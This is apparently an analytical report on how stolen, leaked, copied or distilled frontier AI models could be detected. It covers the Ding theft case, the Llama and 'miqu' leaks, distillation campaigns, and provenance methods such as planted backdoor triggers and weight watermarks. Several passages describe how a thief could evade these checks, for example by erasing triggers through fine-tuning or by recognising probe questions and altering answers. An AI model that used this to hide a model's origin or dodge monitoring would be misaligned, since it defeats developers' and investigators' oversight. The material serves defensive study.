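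A longer silence doesn't rule out innocent explanations. Suppose that in any quarter 5 per cent of ordinary groups stop publishing because a leader has moved or a grant has run out, that the rest have a 1.8 per cent chance of publishing nothing, and that 80 per cent of groups that switch to secret work fall silent. The probability of an empty quarter for an ordinary group is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.018, or about 6.7 per cent. An empty quarter is therefore about 12 times as likely for a group that has gone secret (0.80 / 0.067). If one group in 1,000 goes secret in a given quarter, the probability that a silent group is one of them is about 1.2 per cent.

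Real papers also appear less regularly than a Poisson process would predict. AI researchers write for a few large conferences, so a group that publishes sixteen papers a year may release them in two bursts and publish nothing in half the quarters. Slower journals cause the opposite problem, because a group's old work can keep appearing for a year or more after the group has gone secret, which hides when it did so.

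### Why silence says less about AI

American companies have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. If a laboratory imposed such a delay on a group that had published four papers a quarter, the group would publish nothing for two quarters. Chance would produce that gap only about once in 3,000 times (e⁻⁸), so an analyst could safely rule it out, but would be wrong to suspect a secret state programme when the cause was a company's publication policy.

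Chinese developers have published more of their models' weights, but not all. When Alibaba introduced its largest model, Qwen3-Max, in September 2025, it sold access but did not release the weights. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models.

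A developer that stops publishing the weights of its best model prevents outsiders from comparing them with anyone else's. A company that had copied weights would have reason to do this, but so would one that no longer wanted to give its product away, so the decision is hardly evidence of theft.

A halt in publication would be more informative at a military institute with no product to sell. An analyst might find that a laboratory that had long published on, say, adapting language models for cyber operations had stopped, while similar laboratories continued. The analyst would then look up the authors. If they now publish on another subject or from another employer, the explanation is probably ordinary. If they have all stopped publishing, secret work becomes more likely, although China's reported limits on researchers' travel could also reduce their conference papers. Even then, the gap would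 not show whether the laboratory was running a stolen model or one it had trained itself.

A careful censor can avoid leaving a gap in the published record. Breit's committee allowed harmless papers on fission to appear, and a military laboratory could likewise keep up its usual number of papers by publishing its less important work.

### The loss of Chinese sources

Some gaps appear because foreign readers have lost access to the records. The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) dates China's tightening of access to September 2022, when the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, began enforcing rules on large data exports. According to the American Foreign Policy Council, the regulator told data providers in March 2023 to restrict foreign access to company registrations, patents, procurement documents, academic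 journals and statistical yearbooks.

The most visible loss of access was to the database China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI). *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (Times Higher Education, 2023) estimates that CNKI holds more than 90 per cent of the scholarly work published in China. From 1 April, foreign subscribers could no longer download the full text of four kinds of material, according to *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (Council on East Asian Libraries, 2023). The suspension did not cover ordinary journal articles, although an earlier copyright dispute had already removed some of them. Some of the suspended material later came back, on dates listed in *Important Notice* (HKU Libraries, University of Hong Kong).

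Company data became harder to get at about the same time. Schneider and Zhang (2023) reported in *China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime* that research organisations were having trouble renewing subscriptions to the financial data service Wind, the company database Qichacha and CNKI.

| Source | Restriction | What foreign analysts lost |
|---|---|---|
| CNKI theses and conference papers | From 1 April 2023; restored in Hong Kong on 1 July 2023 | Detailed accounts of experiments, often by students at military universities |
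| CNKI statistics | From 1 April 2023; restored in Hong Kong on 1 April 2024 | Official figures for industries and regions |
| CNKI patents | From 1 April 2023; HKU Libraries still list them as suspended | A convenient Chinese full-text search |
| Wind | Foreign access to company registration data cut by May 2023 | Ownership of companies that supply the military |
| Tianyancha, a company database | Closed to internet addresses outside mainland China by July 2023 | Shareholders, managers and links between companies |
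| PLA procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 | Offline by February 2026 | The originals behind CSET's quotations |

CNKI's suspension mostly made patent searches slower, because foreign databases also carry Chinese patents. Company records are harder to replace, because a tender may name an obscure subsidiary and only the registry shows who owns it. The National University of Defence Technology was still posting new procurement documents on its own website in July 2026, so the loss of procurement records has so far mainly made it harder to check the requests that Probasco and colleagues quote.

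Restrictions like these can make it look as if a university has stopped publishing. An analyst who relied on CNKI downloads to count theses from a military university would have found none between April and July 2023, just as if the university had started keeping them secret. An analyst can catch this mistake by also counting theses from civilian universities. If they all stop on the same day, the database has changed and the research is probably continuing.

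### Did publishing close the sources?

In May 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that American research had helped to bring about the restrictions. According to Bloomberg's summary, *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says*, people with knowledge of the matter told the Journal that senior Chinese officials had grown alarmed at think-tank reports that used public data to study sensitive subjects, such as cooperation between the military and private organisations. The Journal named CSET and CNAS as sources of such reports. CSET confirmed in *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid* on Chinese data that it had received notice of changes to its CNKI access in March, and said that this would not discourage it.

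If the Journal was right, analysts who publish their findings lose access to their sources, because each report shows the owner of the records which ones foreigners find useful. An agency that read the same records without publishing could keep reading them for years.

CSET researchers replied in TIME that their work with Chinese data had a reputation for being accurate, balanced and responsible. CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) argues that the restrictions make both countries less safe, because rivals that know less about each other are more likely to miscalculate. Both organisations have an interest in keeping their access. Neither point directly answers the objection, since even an accurate and stabilising report can lead an official to close the database it used.

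The reports were probably only part of the reason Beijing restricted access to records. The export rules came into force six months before the March instruction, and Beijing restricted statistical yearbooks as well as military records. The Journal described a wider campaign to control what the world hears about China. If the reports had not been published, legislators and the public would have learned nothing from the records, and nobody outside government could have corrected mistakes in reading them.

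CSET does not identify the PLA requests it quotes. This protects the remaining sources, but readers have to trust the translation and the selection. An organisation could do better by saving copies of such requests and letting outside reviewers read them in confidence before it publishes.

Closing records to foreigners also hinders university libraries more than intelligence services, which can arrange to connect from an address in mainland China. A library can't easily do so without breaking its contract. If the PLA hid its tenders completely, it would lose the new suppliers it wants to reach.

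### Planted and inflated documents

An owner who knows that foreigners are reading can also mislead them. Beria suspected the British of this. Holloway writes that the Cambridge spies' reports seemed too good to Beria, who thought they might be a trap. History Today's *Radioactive Leak* says he feared that Britain and America wanted to lure the Soviet Union into an expensive scientific dead end. The MAUD report, which he distrusted, was genuine. It reached Moscow in October 1941, and almost a year passed before Stalin ordered the work to resume. Beria's suspicion accounts for only part of that delay, since the German army was advancing on Moscow at the time.

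The Soviet Union had physicists who could check such a document. Two of them had calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily, and the MAUD report gave 25 pounds, or 11 kilograms. The agreement was weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations built on the same paper by Peierls, and an error there could have misled both teams. When Kurchatov saw the report in late 1942, he judged that very good physicists had written it. After the spy Klaus Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, Kurchatov's deputy Yulii Khariton had his team verify all of it themselves.

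Most misleading documents on AI probably result from ordinary incentives in procurement and research. A military buyer may ask for more than it expects to get, to justify a budget or leave room for bargaining. A contractor that wants the next contract will describe a prototype as a finished product. An author has to persuade reviewers that a system is new, and may test it on easy data. None of them needs to have foreign readers in mind, but an analyst who takes all three at their word will conclude that the military has a working system when it has only a tender, a prototype and favourable test results.

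Analysts can ask how risky or difficult it would be to fake a claim. A false claim in a brochure involves almost no risk or effort. A listed company that invents a customer in its annual report risks punishment by regulators, and a ministry faking a data centre would have to build something that gives off heat. Analysts can also check whether reported numbers fit together, since anyone inventing them has to keep them consistent. DeepSeek's reported chip-hours for V3, for example, fit the size of the model and the amount of training text. A second document from somebody with a different motive also helps. A contractor's claims about a new command system become more believable if the buyer's maintenance office later complains about its faults.

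Such checks guard against exaggeration better than concealment. A laboratory running stolen weights might describe the model truthfully in every respect except its origin. The restrictions on Chinese data make both problems worse. Foreign analysts used company registries to check whether a supplier had the capital and the owners to do what it claimed. After 2023, they had to assume that officials had considered which records to leave open.

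## How quickly were earlier leaks, thefts and copying noticed?

Flyorov wrote to Stalin about the missing fission papers nearly two years after they stopped appearing. The dates are better known for AI work that was leaked, stolen or copied. They include when somebody took the material, when a public trace of it appeared, when somebody recognised the trace and when the public learned of it. The whole process has taken from about a day to almost two years.

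### Weights that leakers posted online

NovelAI, an American company that sells AI tools for writing stories and drawing pictures, launched an image generator on 3 October 2022. The company said an intruder broke into its code repositories on 6 October. Within about a day, the source code and the model's weights were circulating on the message board 4chan, and NovelAI had confirmed the breach. Users soon checked whether they had the real model by trying to reproduce a picture of an anime character that NovelAI's service had made. They could test it this way because an image generator produces practically the same picture every time it gets the same prompt, settings and starting number.

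Meta announced its first Llama models on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March somebody posted a download link on 4chan. The leaker can't have had the files for more than about a week. The technology press was reporting the leak by 8 March, and on 10 March a programmer, Georgi Gerganov, released software that ran the smallest Llama on an ordinary laptop.

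The third leak was slightly harder to identify. On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, without saying where it came from. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral offered only as a paid service, and that it used Mistral's prompt format. Three days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old Mistral model.

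The model was recognised within three days of being posted. Mensch said that its main training had finished on the day Mistral released its 7B model, 27 September 2023, so the employee could have held a copy for up to four months before posting it. Outsiders had no way of noticing during that time, and the customer was entitled to have the file.

All three leakers wanted other people to have the weights, and put them where thousands of enthusiasts would try them and could compare them with a known original. These cases are good evidence of how quickly a crowd recognises a published model, but very weak evidence of how quickly anyone would notice a thief who kept the weights private.

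### Kimi inside Cursor

A company can also sell a service built on another developer's model without saying so. On 19 March 2026, Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, released a model called Composer 2 and presented it as its own work. According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn found the model's origin within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that passes messages between an application and the internet, and saw that the model's identifier in the outgoing requests contained the text "kimi-k2p5-rl". This pointed to Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, further trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks.

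Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception, and the company soon blocked it again. The outside developer probably made the discovery first, and Moonshot's staff may have confirmed it. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) credits the discovery to Moonshot employees who examined the model, but Moonshot's public statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced on 20 March, responded to reports that were already circulating.

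Cursor had not stolen anything. Moonshot had published K2.5 in late January, and said in its statement that Cursor was using the model through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised partnership. A Cursor co-founder said it had been a mistake not to mention Kimi at the launch. If Cursor began work only after K2.5 came out, its use of the model went unnoticed for at most seven weeks.

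Composer 2's test scores would not have revealed its origin. A Cursor employee said that only about a quarter of the total compute had gone into the Kimi base and that the additional training had changed the results. Cursor had not released its weights either, so outsiders could not compare them with Kimi's. They found the origin because somebody had left a descriptive label in a product that anyone could install. A thief could quickly rename the model, and if only a military unit used the system, no outside customers could inspect its traffic.

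### Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft from an AI developer went unnoticed for far longer. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the systems that run its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, Ding uploaded confidential material to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* puts the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages.

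Google recorded these transfers as they happened but did not recognise them. Ding copied text and screenshots into the notes application on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed the authors' names and folder details that the monitoring software relied on. The Wire China reports that the software for tracking uploads and downloads logged six million events a day. At that rate, Ding's documents made up about one in every 1.7 million events while he was uploading them.

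The first public trace appeared on 24 November 2023, when Ding presented a start-up to investors in Beijing. According to a slide, the company would "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. The next day, the incubator that organised the event published a summary with a biography of Ding.

Google became suspicious a week later for a different reason. Ding uploaded 66 more files on 2 December, according to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*. Some contained information about Google employees, so the security team wondered whether Ding was planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator held a video call on 8 December with Ding, who was in China while an intern swiped Ding's badge at the office in California. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that the files had been deleted, and the investigator closed the case.

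On 28 or 29 December somebody outside Google told the company about the Beijing presentation. Investigators reviewed Ding's past network activity only after this tip, and found the uploads of 2022 and 2023, according to DIGITIMES's *Chinese ex-Google employee stole company's AI secrets while moonlighting*. Google went to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents searched Ding's home the next day, one day before Ding was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. The public learned of the case on 6 March, when prosecutors unsealed the indictment.

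Google discovered the theft 19 months after the first upload and almost eight months after the last of the main series, but only about five weeks after the first public trace. The evidence had been in Google's logs throughout, but nobody had a reason to look for it until Ding advertised.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* describes the files as secrets about Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. These secrets would help somebody build a supercomputer for training models, but they did not include model weights, so Ding would still have had to train a model.

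A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. In August, the judge threw out the seven counts of economic espionage because there was too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The seven counts of trade-secret theft stood. On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). In October, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

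Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the files to anyone, or even opened them after the upload. Investigators had full access to the laptop, the accounts and the messages and could date the copying to the day, yet they did not show that a Chinese company had used the secrets. Analysts working only from public sources would have much less evidence.

A victim may also notice a theft and not disclose it. An intruder read OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that executives had told staff about it in April 2023 but had not informed the public or the FBI. They believed that the intruder had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual. The public therefore learned of the breach at least 14 months after the company did.

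### Distillation and the providers' logs

A company that distils another developer's model has to query it many times, so the provider has many chances to notice. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A busy programmer could easily reach the average of nearly 700 exchanges per account, so the accounts looked suspicious mainly as a group. Hundreds of them together sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, and some shared payment methods and synchronised their requests.

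MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic traced them to the companies using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same customers. Open sources also helped identify the companies. Details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests matched its public product plans. Anthropic needed its logs to find the campaigns, but an outsider could have supplied some of the information that identified the companies behind them.

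Anthropic did not say when the campaigns had begun. According to The Next Web, American agencies later dated the start of Moonshot's campaign to mid-2025, about eight months before the public heard of it. Anthropic must have known sooner, but how much sooner is unknown. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's launch.

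The agencies date the start of DeepSeek's campaigns to late 2024. One to four months later, in January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. OpenAI repeated the accusation in a February 2026 letter to Congress, which Defense One (2026) quotes as describing "new, obfuscated methods". The quickest accusation concerned Kimi K3, which a White House official linked to Anthropic's Fable three weeks after Fable's public release.

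The government took up the companies' complaint. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* describes a memorandum of 23 April in which the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly Chinese entities of using proxy accounts to copy American models. He named no companies but promised to share intelligence with American developers. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that on 22 April a House committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions on them.

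On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named the companies in a joint advisory, which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) of obtaining billions of tokens from American models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies listed 18 American models that Moonshot had allegedly distilled. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* quotes the agencies as saying that the companies spread their requests over several providers "to avoid single-point detection".

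Most of this detail could only have come from the records of the companies that handled the requests. Papers and job adverts don't reveal that a customer switches automatically to another route when a provider blocks one, or that it tests whether the provider has altered its answers. The agencies' advice also suggests this, since they told developers to improve their own detection and share intelligence with one another. But the agencies' statement that the campaigns were "likely" known to the Chinese government must rest on other intelligence or on inference, because the companies' logs could not have supported it.

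China rejected the accusations each time. Its embassy in Washington called the April memorandum "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In September an embassy spokesman described the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Ministry of Commerce said on 9 September that the allegations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American campaign as a sign of unease about Chinese progress, especially in open-source models.

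Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because no independent examination of the logs has been published. The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used its disclosure to argue for export controls that it already supported. But Chinese researchers have named American models as teacher models in their own papers, so some distillation did take place. The claims about its scale and the use of false accounts depend on the providers' word.

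Providers also have a reason to delay going public. The agencies suggested subtly changing the answers sent to suspected distillers, which works only while the suspects don't know about it. A distillation case may therefore become public long after the provider discovers it.

### The lags compared

The table measures each delay from the date of the act, where that is known. For papers and procurement, it measures from the release of the model concerned, because outsiders don't know when the team or buyer first used it. Those figures, and the ones marked "up to", are upper limits.

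| Case | Act to first public trace | Trace to recognition | Who noticed | Act to public report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI weights, 2022 | About a day | Hours | NovelAI and 4chan users | About a day |
| Llama weights, 2023 | Up to 7 days | Hours | 4chan users | Up to 12 days |
| "miqu" weights, 2024 | Up to 4 months | Up to 3 days | Users, then Mistral | Up to 4 months |
| Kimi in Cursor, 2026 | Up to 7 weeks | Hours | An outside developer | Up to 7 weeks |
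| Ding's files, 2022–23 | 18 months | 5 weeks | An outsider who told Google | 21½ months |
| OpenAI's messages, 2023 | None before the press report | Not applicable | OpenAI | More than 14 months |
| DeepSeek's distillation, from late 2024 | None before the accusation | Not applicable | OpenAI | 1 to 4 months |
| Moonshot's distillation, from mid-2025 | None before the accusation | Not applicable | Anthropic | About 8 months |
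| Papers: ChatBIT | 11 to 16 months | Almost 5 months | Reuters | 15 to 20 months |
| Patents | Normally 18 months from filing | Varies | Whoever searches the register | More than 18 months from filing |
| Procurement: first notice naming DeepSeek | 12 to 64 days | About 4 months | Haver | 5 to 6 months |

People recognised the posted weights and Cursor's product within days because anybody could examine them. Distillation took months to become public, and the providers could detect it only because every request passed through their machines. Repeated requests give a provider more chances to notice. If it had a 1 per cent chance of noticing a distiller on any given day, it would have an 87 per cent chance of doing so within 200 days (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), whereas a thief who copied a set of weights in one day would face the 1 per cent chance only once.

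The Ding case shows the risk of relying on this arithmetic. His uploads lasted almost a year, but Google's software could not recognise the files, so its daily chance of detecting them was close to zero. A theft of weights should be easier to spot in one respect, because the file is so large. Even at a megabyte a page, Ding's documents would have come to about 14 gigabytes, and a four-terabyte model is nearly 300 times that size. But engineers at a frontier developer move such files between machines as part of their work, and a patient thief could send one out in pieces.

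Once a thief runs stolen weights in private, there is no public model to examine, and the victim's servers receive no further requests. The victim may still have a record of the copying, as Google did, but it needs a reason to search for it. Ding gave Google that reason by boasting to investors, which a military laboratory has no need to do.

### The cases nobody has found

The table includes only cases that came to light, which makes discovery look faster than it is. Suppose thieves carry out ten thefts a year, spread evenly, and victims discover half of them after one month and the other half after five years. After three years there have been 30 thefts, and the public knows of about 15. All of those took a month to discover, so an analyst would put the average delay at one month. The true average is 30½ months, but none of the thefts that take five years to discover has come to light yet.

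Statisticians call this right truncation. Epidemiologists faced this problem in the 1980s, when they used data from patients who already had AIDS to estimate how long HIV takes to cause it. People with long incubation periods were missing from the data, so the disease seemed to develop faster than it did. They could partly correct for this because many more patients fell ill later. Nobody can make the same correction for thefts of frontier weights, because none has been confirmed.

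Because of the same bias, careful offenders would be under-represented in the table. Ding gave a public presentation about Google's technology while still employed there, Cursor left Kimi's name in its traffic, and Moonshot's requests contained details that matched its senior staff. The delays in the table are therefore best treated as a lower limit on the delay for a competent state.

Ding was also nearly absent from the table. Google had questioned him and closed the case three weeks before the tip arrived, and when it called the FBI, his flight to Beijing was two days away. Without the tip, the files would probably have left the country with Google knowing about only 66 of them.

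The public learned of Ding's theft 21½ months after it began. If a theft of weights took as long to become public, one that began after late February 2025 would still be unknown to the public in early December 2026.

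## Which signals would single out stolen weights?

A developer that suspects a theft can search its own logs, but outside analysts must start from small public signs. The table compares ten possible signals under the five explanations for a rival's capable model. Here, "home-trained" means that the rival trained the model without using another model's answers.

| Signal | Home-trained | Open-weight | Distilled | Remotely accessed | Stolen |
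|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper naming a closed American model | Possible: authors compare scores with it | Possible: authors compare scores with it | Expected: authors often name the teacher | Expected: customers describe what they used | Unlikely: the name could expose the theft |
| Notice for servers to run a large model offline | Expected: the model needs hardware | Expected: PLA buyers often want this | Expected: the model needs hardware | Unlikely: the provider runs the model | Possible: the thief may already own enough chips |
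| Advert for inference engineers | Expected: somebody has to run the model | Expected: somebody has to run the model | Expected: somebody has to run the model | Unlikely: ordinary programmers can connect to a service | Possible: a state can borrow engineers |
| Staff who have trained large models | Expected: they built it | Possible: adapting a model takes fewer people | Expected: a student model needs training too | Unlikely: the provider did the training | Possible: only a thief who develops the model further needs them |
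| Data centre big enough for training | Expected: training needs it | Unlikely: the download is already trained | Expected: training needs it | Unlikely: the provider has the chips | Unlikely: about 100 chips can run a copy |
| Group stops publishing | Possible: it protects its methods | Possible: staff move or funding ends | Possible: it hides a breach of terms | Possible: staff move or funding ends | Possible: it hides the theft |
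| Weights match a closed American model's | Unlikely: training began from different random numbers | Possible: both may descend from one open model | Unlikely: the student has its own weights | Unlikely: the customer has no file to compare | Expected: unless the thief disguised the copy |
| Answers resemble a closed American model's | Possible: web pages contain chatbot text | Possible: its developer may have distilled it | Expected: the student learned from them | Expected: it is the same model | Expected: it is the same model |
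| Heavy traffic in the American provider's logs | Possible: staff may use the service for other work | Possible: staff may use the service for other work | Expected: distillation takes many requests | Expected: every use is a request | Unlikely: the thief has a copy |
| Skill that no open-weight model has | Possible: with enough compute | Unlikely: by definition | Possible: though students usually trail their teachers | Expected: the best models are closed | Expected: otherwise there was little reason to steal it |

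Matching weights are the only signal that would be likely if the weights were stolen and mostly unlikely otherwise. Outsiders can't check for a match because they have no copy of the closed model, so they would have to rule out other explanations. Suppose a rival's model answers like a closed American one and has a skill that no open-weight model has. If it also works without an internet connection, the rival isn't using the American company's service. If the company finds too few requests in its logs to train a model on, distillation becomes unlikely. That leaves theft, or a rival that is better at developing models than expected. But outsiders won't see the logs, and even the company may miss requests that came through resellers.

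Readers can easily take weak signals as support for an explanation they already favour. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* points out that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by a steady few months since early 2025, and argues that a regular cycle of distillation explains this better than independent innovation. Repeated thefts of weights would also produce a steady lag, as would similar growth rates in the two countries' computing power. China's share of the world's chips is by itself enough to account for a lag of about eight months. The steady lag is therefore only weak evidence for any one of these explanations over the others.

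### A product for sale

The easiest case to detect would be a company selling a product built on stolen weights, such as a programming assistant. The first open signal would probably be customers noticing familiar phrasing or mistakes, as users of "miqu" did within three days. If the original model was also on sale, this would take days or weeks after the launch, but the company would first need time to build the product.

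The most common explanation other than theft would be that the company had distilled the original model or was quietly reselling access to it. Reselling is a large trade. CNAS found that the leading seller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had completed more than 50,000 transactions.

The developer could often tell whether a model uses its stolen weights by training a backdoor into its own model in advance. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* suggests making the model respond to a secret trigger in a way that only the developer would recognise. If the planted response were a random 20-digit number, an unrelated model would have almost no chance of producing it. A model distilled from the developer's almost certainly wouldn't produce it either, because nobody would have typed the trigger while collecting the training data.

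A reseller's product would give the right number because its requests reach the real model, but the trigger would then appear in the developer's logs a moment later. The right number with no matching log entry would therefore suggest a copy. However, cloud companies also run American models for their customers, and Amazon promises not to share its customers' requests with the developer. Amazon would have to search its own records before the developer could rule out a reseller who had bought access there.

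A thief might erase the trigger by training the model further. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that doesn't need one. The developer uses its own model's next-token scores to choose revealing questions, and needs only text answers from the suspect model. But the method assumes that the suspect model's owner hasn't adapted the service to recognise such questions and change the answers, and a thief would have a strong motive to do so.

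If the company published its weights, the developer could compare the two files directly. A match would still leave open who had copied whom, or whether both had started from the same open-weight model, which is a real possibility given Cursor's use of Kimi. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third related model to work out which model is the parent. Training moves a model's weights away from its parent's, and two models trained separately from one parent usually move in almost unrelated directions. Measured from the parent, the cosine of the angle between the two movements is close to 0. Measured from one child, the paths to the parent and to the other child partly coincide, and the cosine is about 0.71 (1/√2) if both children moved equally far from the parent. The model from which the cosine is lowest is probably the parent.

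This rule correctly identified the parent in 95.3 per cent of decisions on 176 published language models from 16 families. An American developer would have plenty of unpublished versions of its own model to use as the third model.

Banerjee doubts that a state would release or sell a stolen model, because exposure would harm the state diplomatically and prompt American laboratories to tighten their security. States therefore have the most reason to avoid release or sale, the uses that outsiders could detect fastest.

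### A model on an isolated network

A military unit that ran stolen weights on a closed network would have no customers to notice anything. The first open signal would probably be a procurement notice for chips, or for a contractor to install the system. Buyers began naming DeepSeek in notices within about two months of its release, but outsiders took between four months and two years to report the ones they found. The lag from theft to public report could therefore range from about five months to more than two years, if the unit published a notice at all.

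The most common innocent explanation for a notice seeking chips is that the buyer wants to run an open-weight model, as with the laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s for DeepSeek and Qwen. McFaul and Bresnick report that PLA units seeking American computing power most often tried to buy chips outright, so such a notice is not unusual. Notices can also be vague about their purpose. In July 2025 a buyer asked for a server with Nvidia H20 chips to simulate a "demonstration and verification system", which could describe almost any project. McFaul and Bresnick also believe that commercial laboratories, not the Chinese government, are developing the country's most capable models. A PLA unit with a good model therefore probably got it from one of those companies.

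Text the model writes may still leave the network. A propaganda unit has to publish its posts, and hackers have to send messages to their victims. If the developer could recognise its model's writing, it would not need access to the machine that produced the text.

### Recognising a stolen model's writing

An ordinary text watermark can't identify stolen weights, because the provider's software adds it and a thief can run the weights with other software. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) proposes putting the watermark in the weights instead. The method works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few small sub-networks called experts. The developer trains three experts to favour a secret quarter of the vocabulary. The model then slightly favours those words, but only when the router sends a token to one of those experts.

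To test a suspicious text, the developer runs it through its own marked copy to find the places where those experts would have been active. It then counts how many of the tokens that follow are on the secret list, and compares the count with what an unmarked copy of the model would have produced:

Z = (H − Σμ) / √Σμ(1 − μ)

H is the number of listed tokens, and μ is the unmarked model's probability of choosing a listed token at each of those places. In a text with 100 such places and a μ of 0.25 at each, an innocent writer would use about 25 listed tokens on average. A count of 40 would give a Z of 15 / 4.33, or about 3.5.

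Te Lintelo and colleagues detected 92.5 per cent of marked texts across eight models, with a false-positive rate of about 1 per cent. They needed only 300 tokens, or about 225 words by RAND's rule of thumb of three words to four tokens. After an attacker trained the model for another 1,000 steps, detection fell to between 60 and 66 per cent.

The false-positive rate depends on which innocent text the developer uses to set the test's threshold. When te Lintelo and colleagues used only the unmarked model's own writing, the test wrongly flagged 4.7 per cent of human texts for one model and 2.9 per cent for another. They therefore used four kinds of innocent text and chose the strictest resulting threshold. Even a 1 per cent rate is too high for searching through large numbers of posts. If a stolen model had written 20 of 10,000 propaganda posts, the test would flag 18 or 19 of them along with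 about 100 innocent ones. The test is much better suited to checking posts that an analyst already has some reason to suspect.

The four kinds of innocent text did not include text from paying customers of the marked model, which would also carry the mark. A propagandist who had bought access to the model would therefore look the same as one who had stolen it. The developer could solve this by giving each copy its own mark, so that text with the mark of a copy used only in-house would point to theft. This looks feasible, because the researchers tried three different marks on each model.

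The mark lowered accuracy by 0.4 per cent on average across five benchmarks, but by 1 to 3.5 per cent on a programming test, and programming is one of the main things customers pay for. A developer would have to add the mark before the theft, so the method does not help with weights already stolen.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that requires no change to the model. Developers randomly order their training examples, and a model memorizes the later ones slightly better. If a suspect's text fits late examples better than early ones, it probably depends on that training run. The test has a provable limit on false positives, and a developer that kept a record of the order could apply it to a model stolen years ago. But text that a customer generates with the model also depends on the training run, so this test, too, needs an unreleased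 model or good logs to separate theft from ordinary use.

### A model that trains other models

A laboratory might instead use stolen weights privately, to generate training data for its own models or to help its researchers. The first public sign would probably be an unexpectedly good model from that laboratory. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July, so a laboratory on a similar schedule might show the benefit within about six months. The most common innocent explanation would be better engineering, followed by distillation through the American company's ordinary service.

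Watermarks in the weights could help even after distillation. When te Lintelo and colleagues distilled a marked model into a student with an ordinary architecture, they still detected the mark in 79 to 81 per cent of the student's texts. If the developer had never released the marked model, the student's creators could not have obtained the mark through paid access.

A drop in requests might also be a sign of theft. A laboratory that had been distilling an American model and then stole its weights would no longer need to send thousands of requests through false accounts. If the requests stopped while the laboratory's models kept improving, the American company would have reason to look for a theft. But the laboratory might instead have found a reseller that hid it better, or moved to another company's model. Only the companies that handled the requests could check whether it had.

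If the laboratory's engineers used the stolen model only to write code and plan experiments, they might leave no recognisable text in public. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that secret models used only inside an organisation are harder to monitor than models it offers to others, and proposes learning about them through spies, leaks, whistleblowers and hacking.

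### How much two clues can prove

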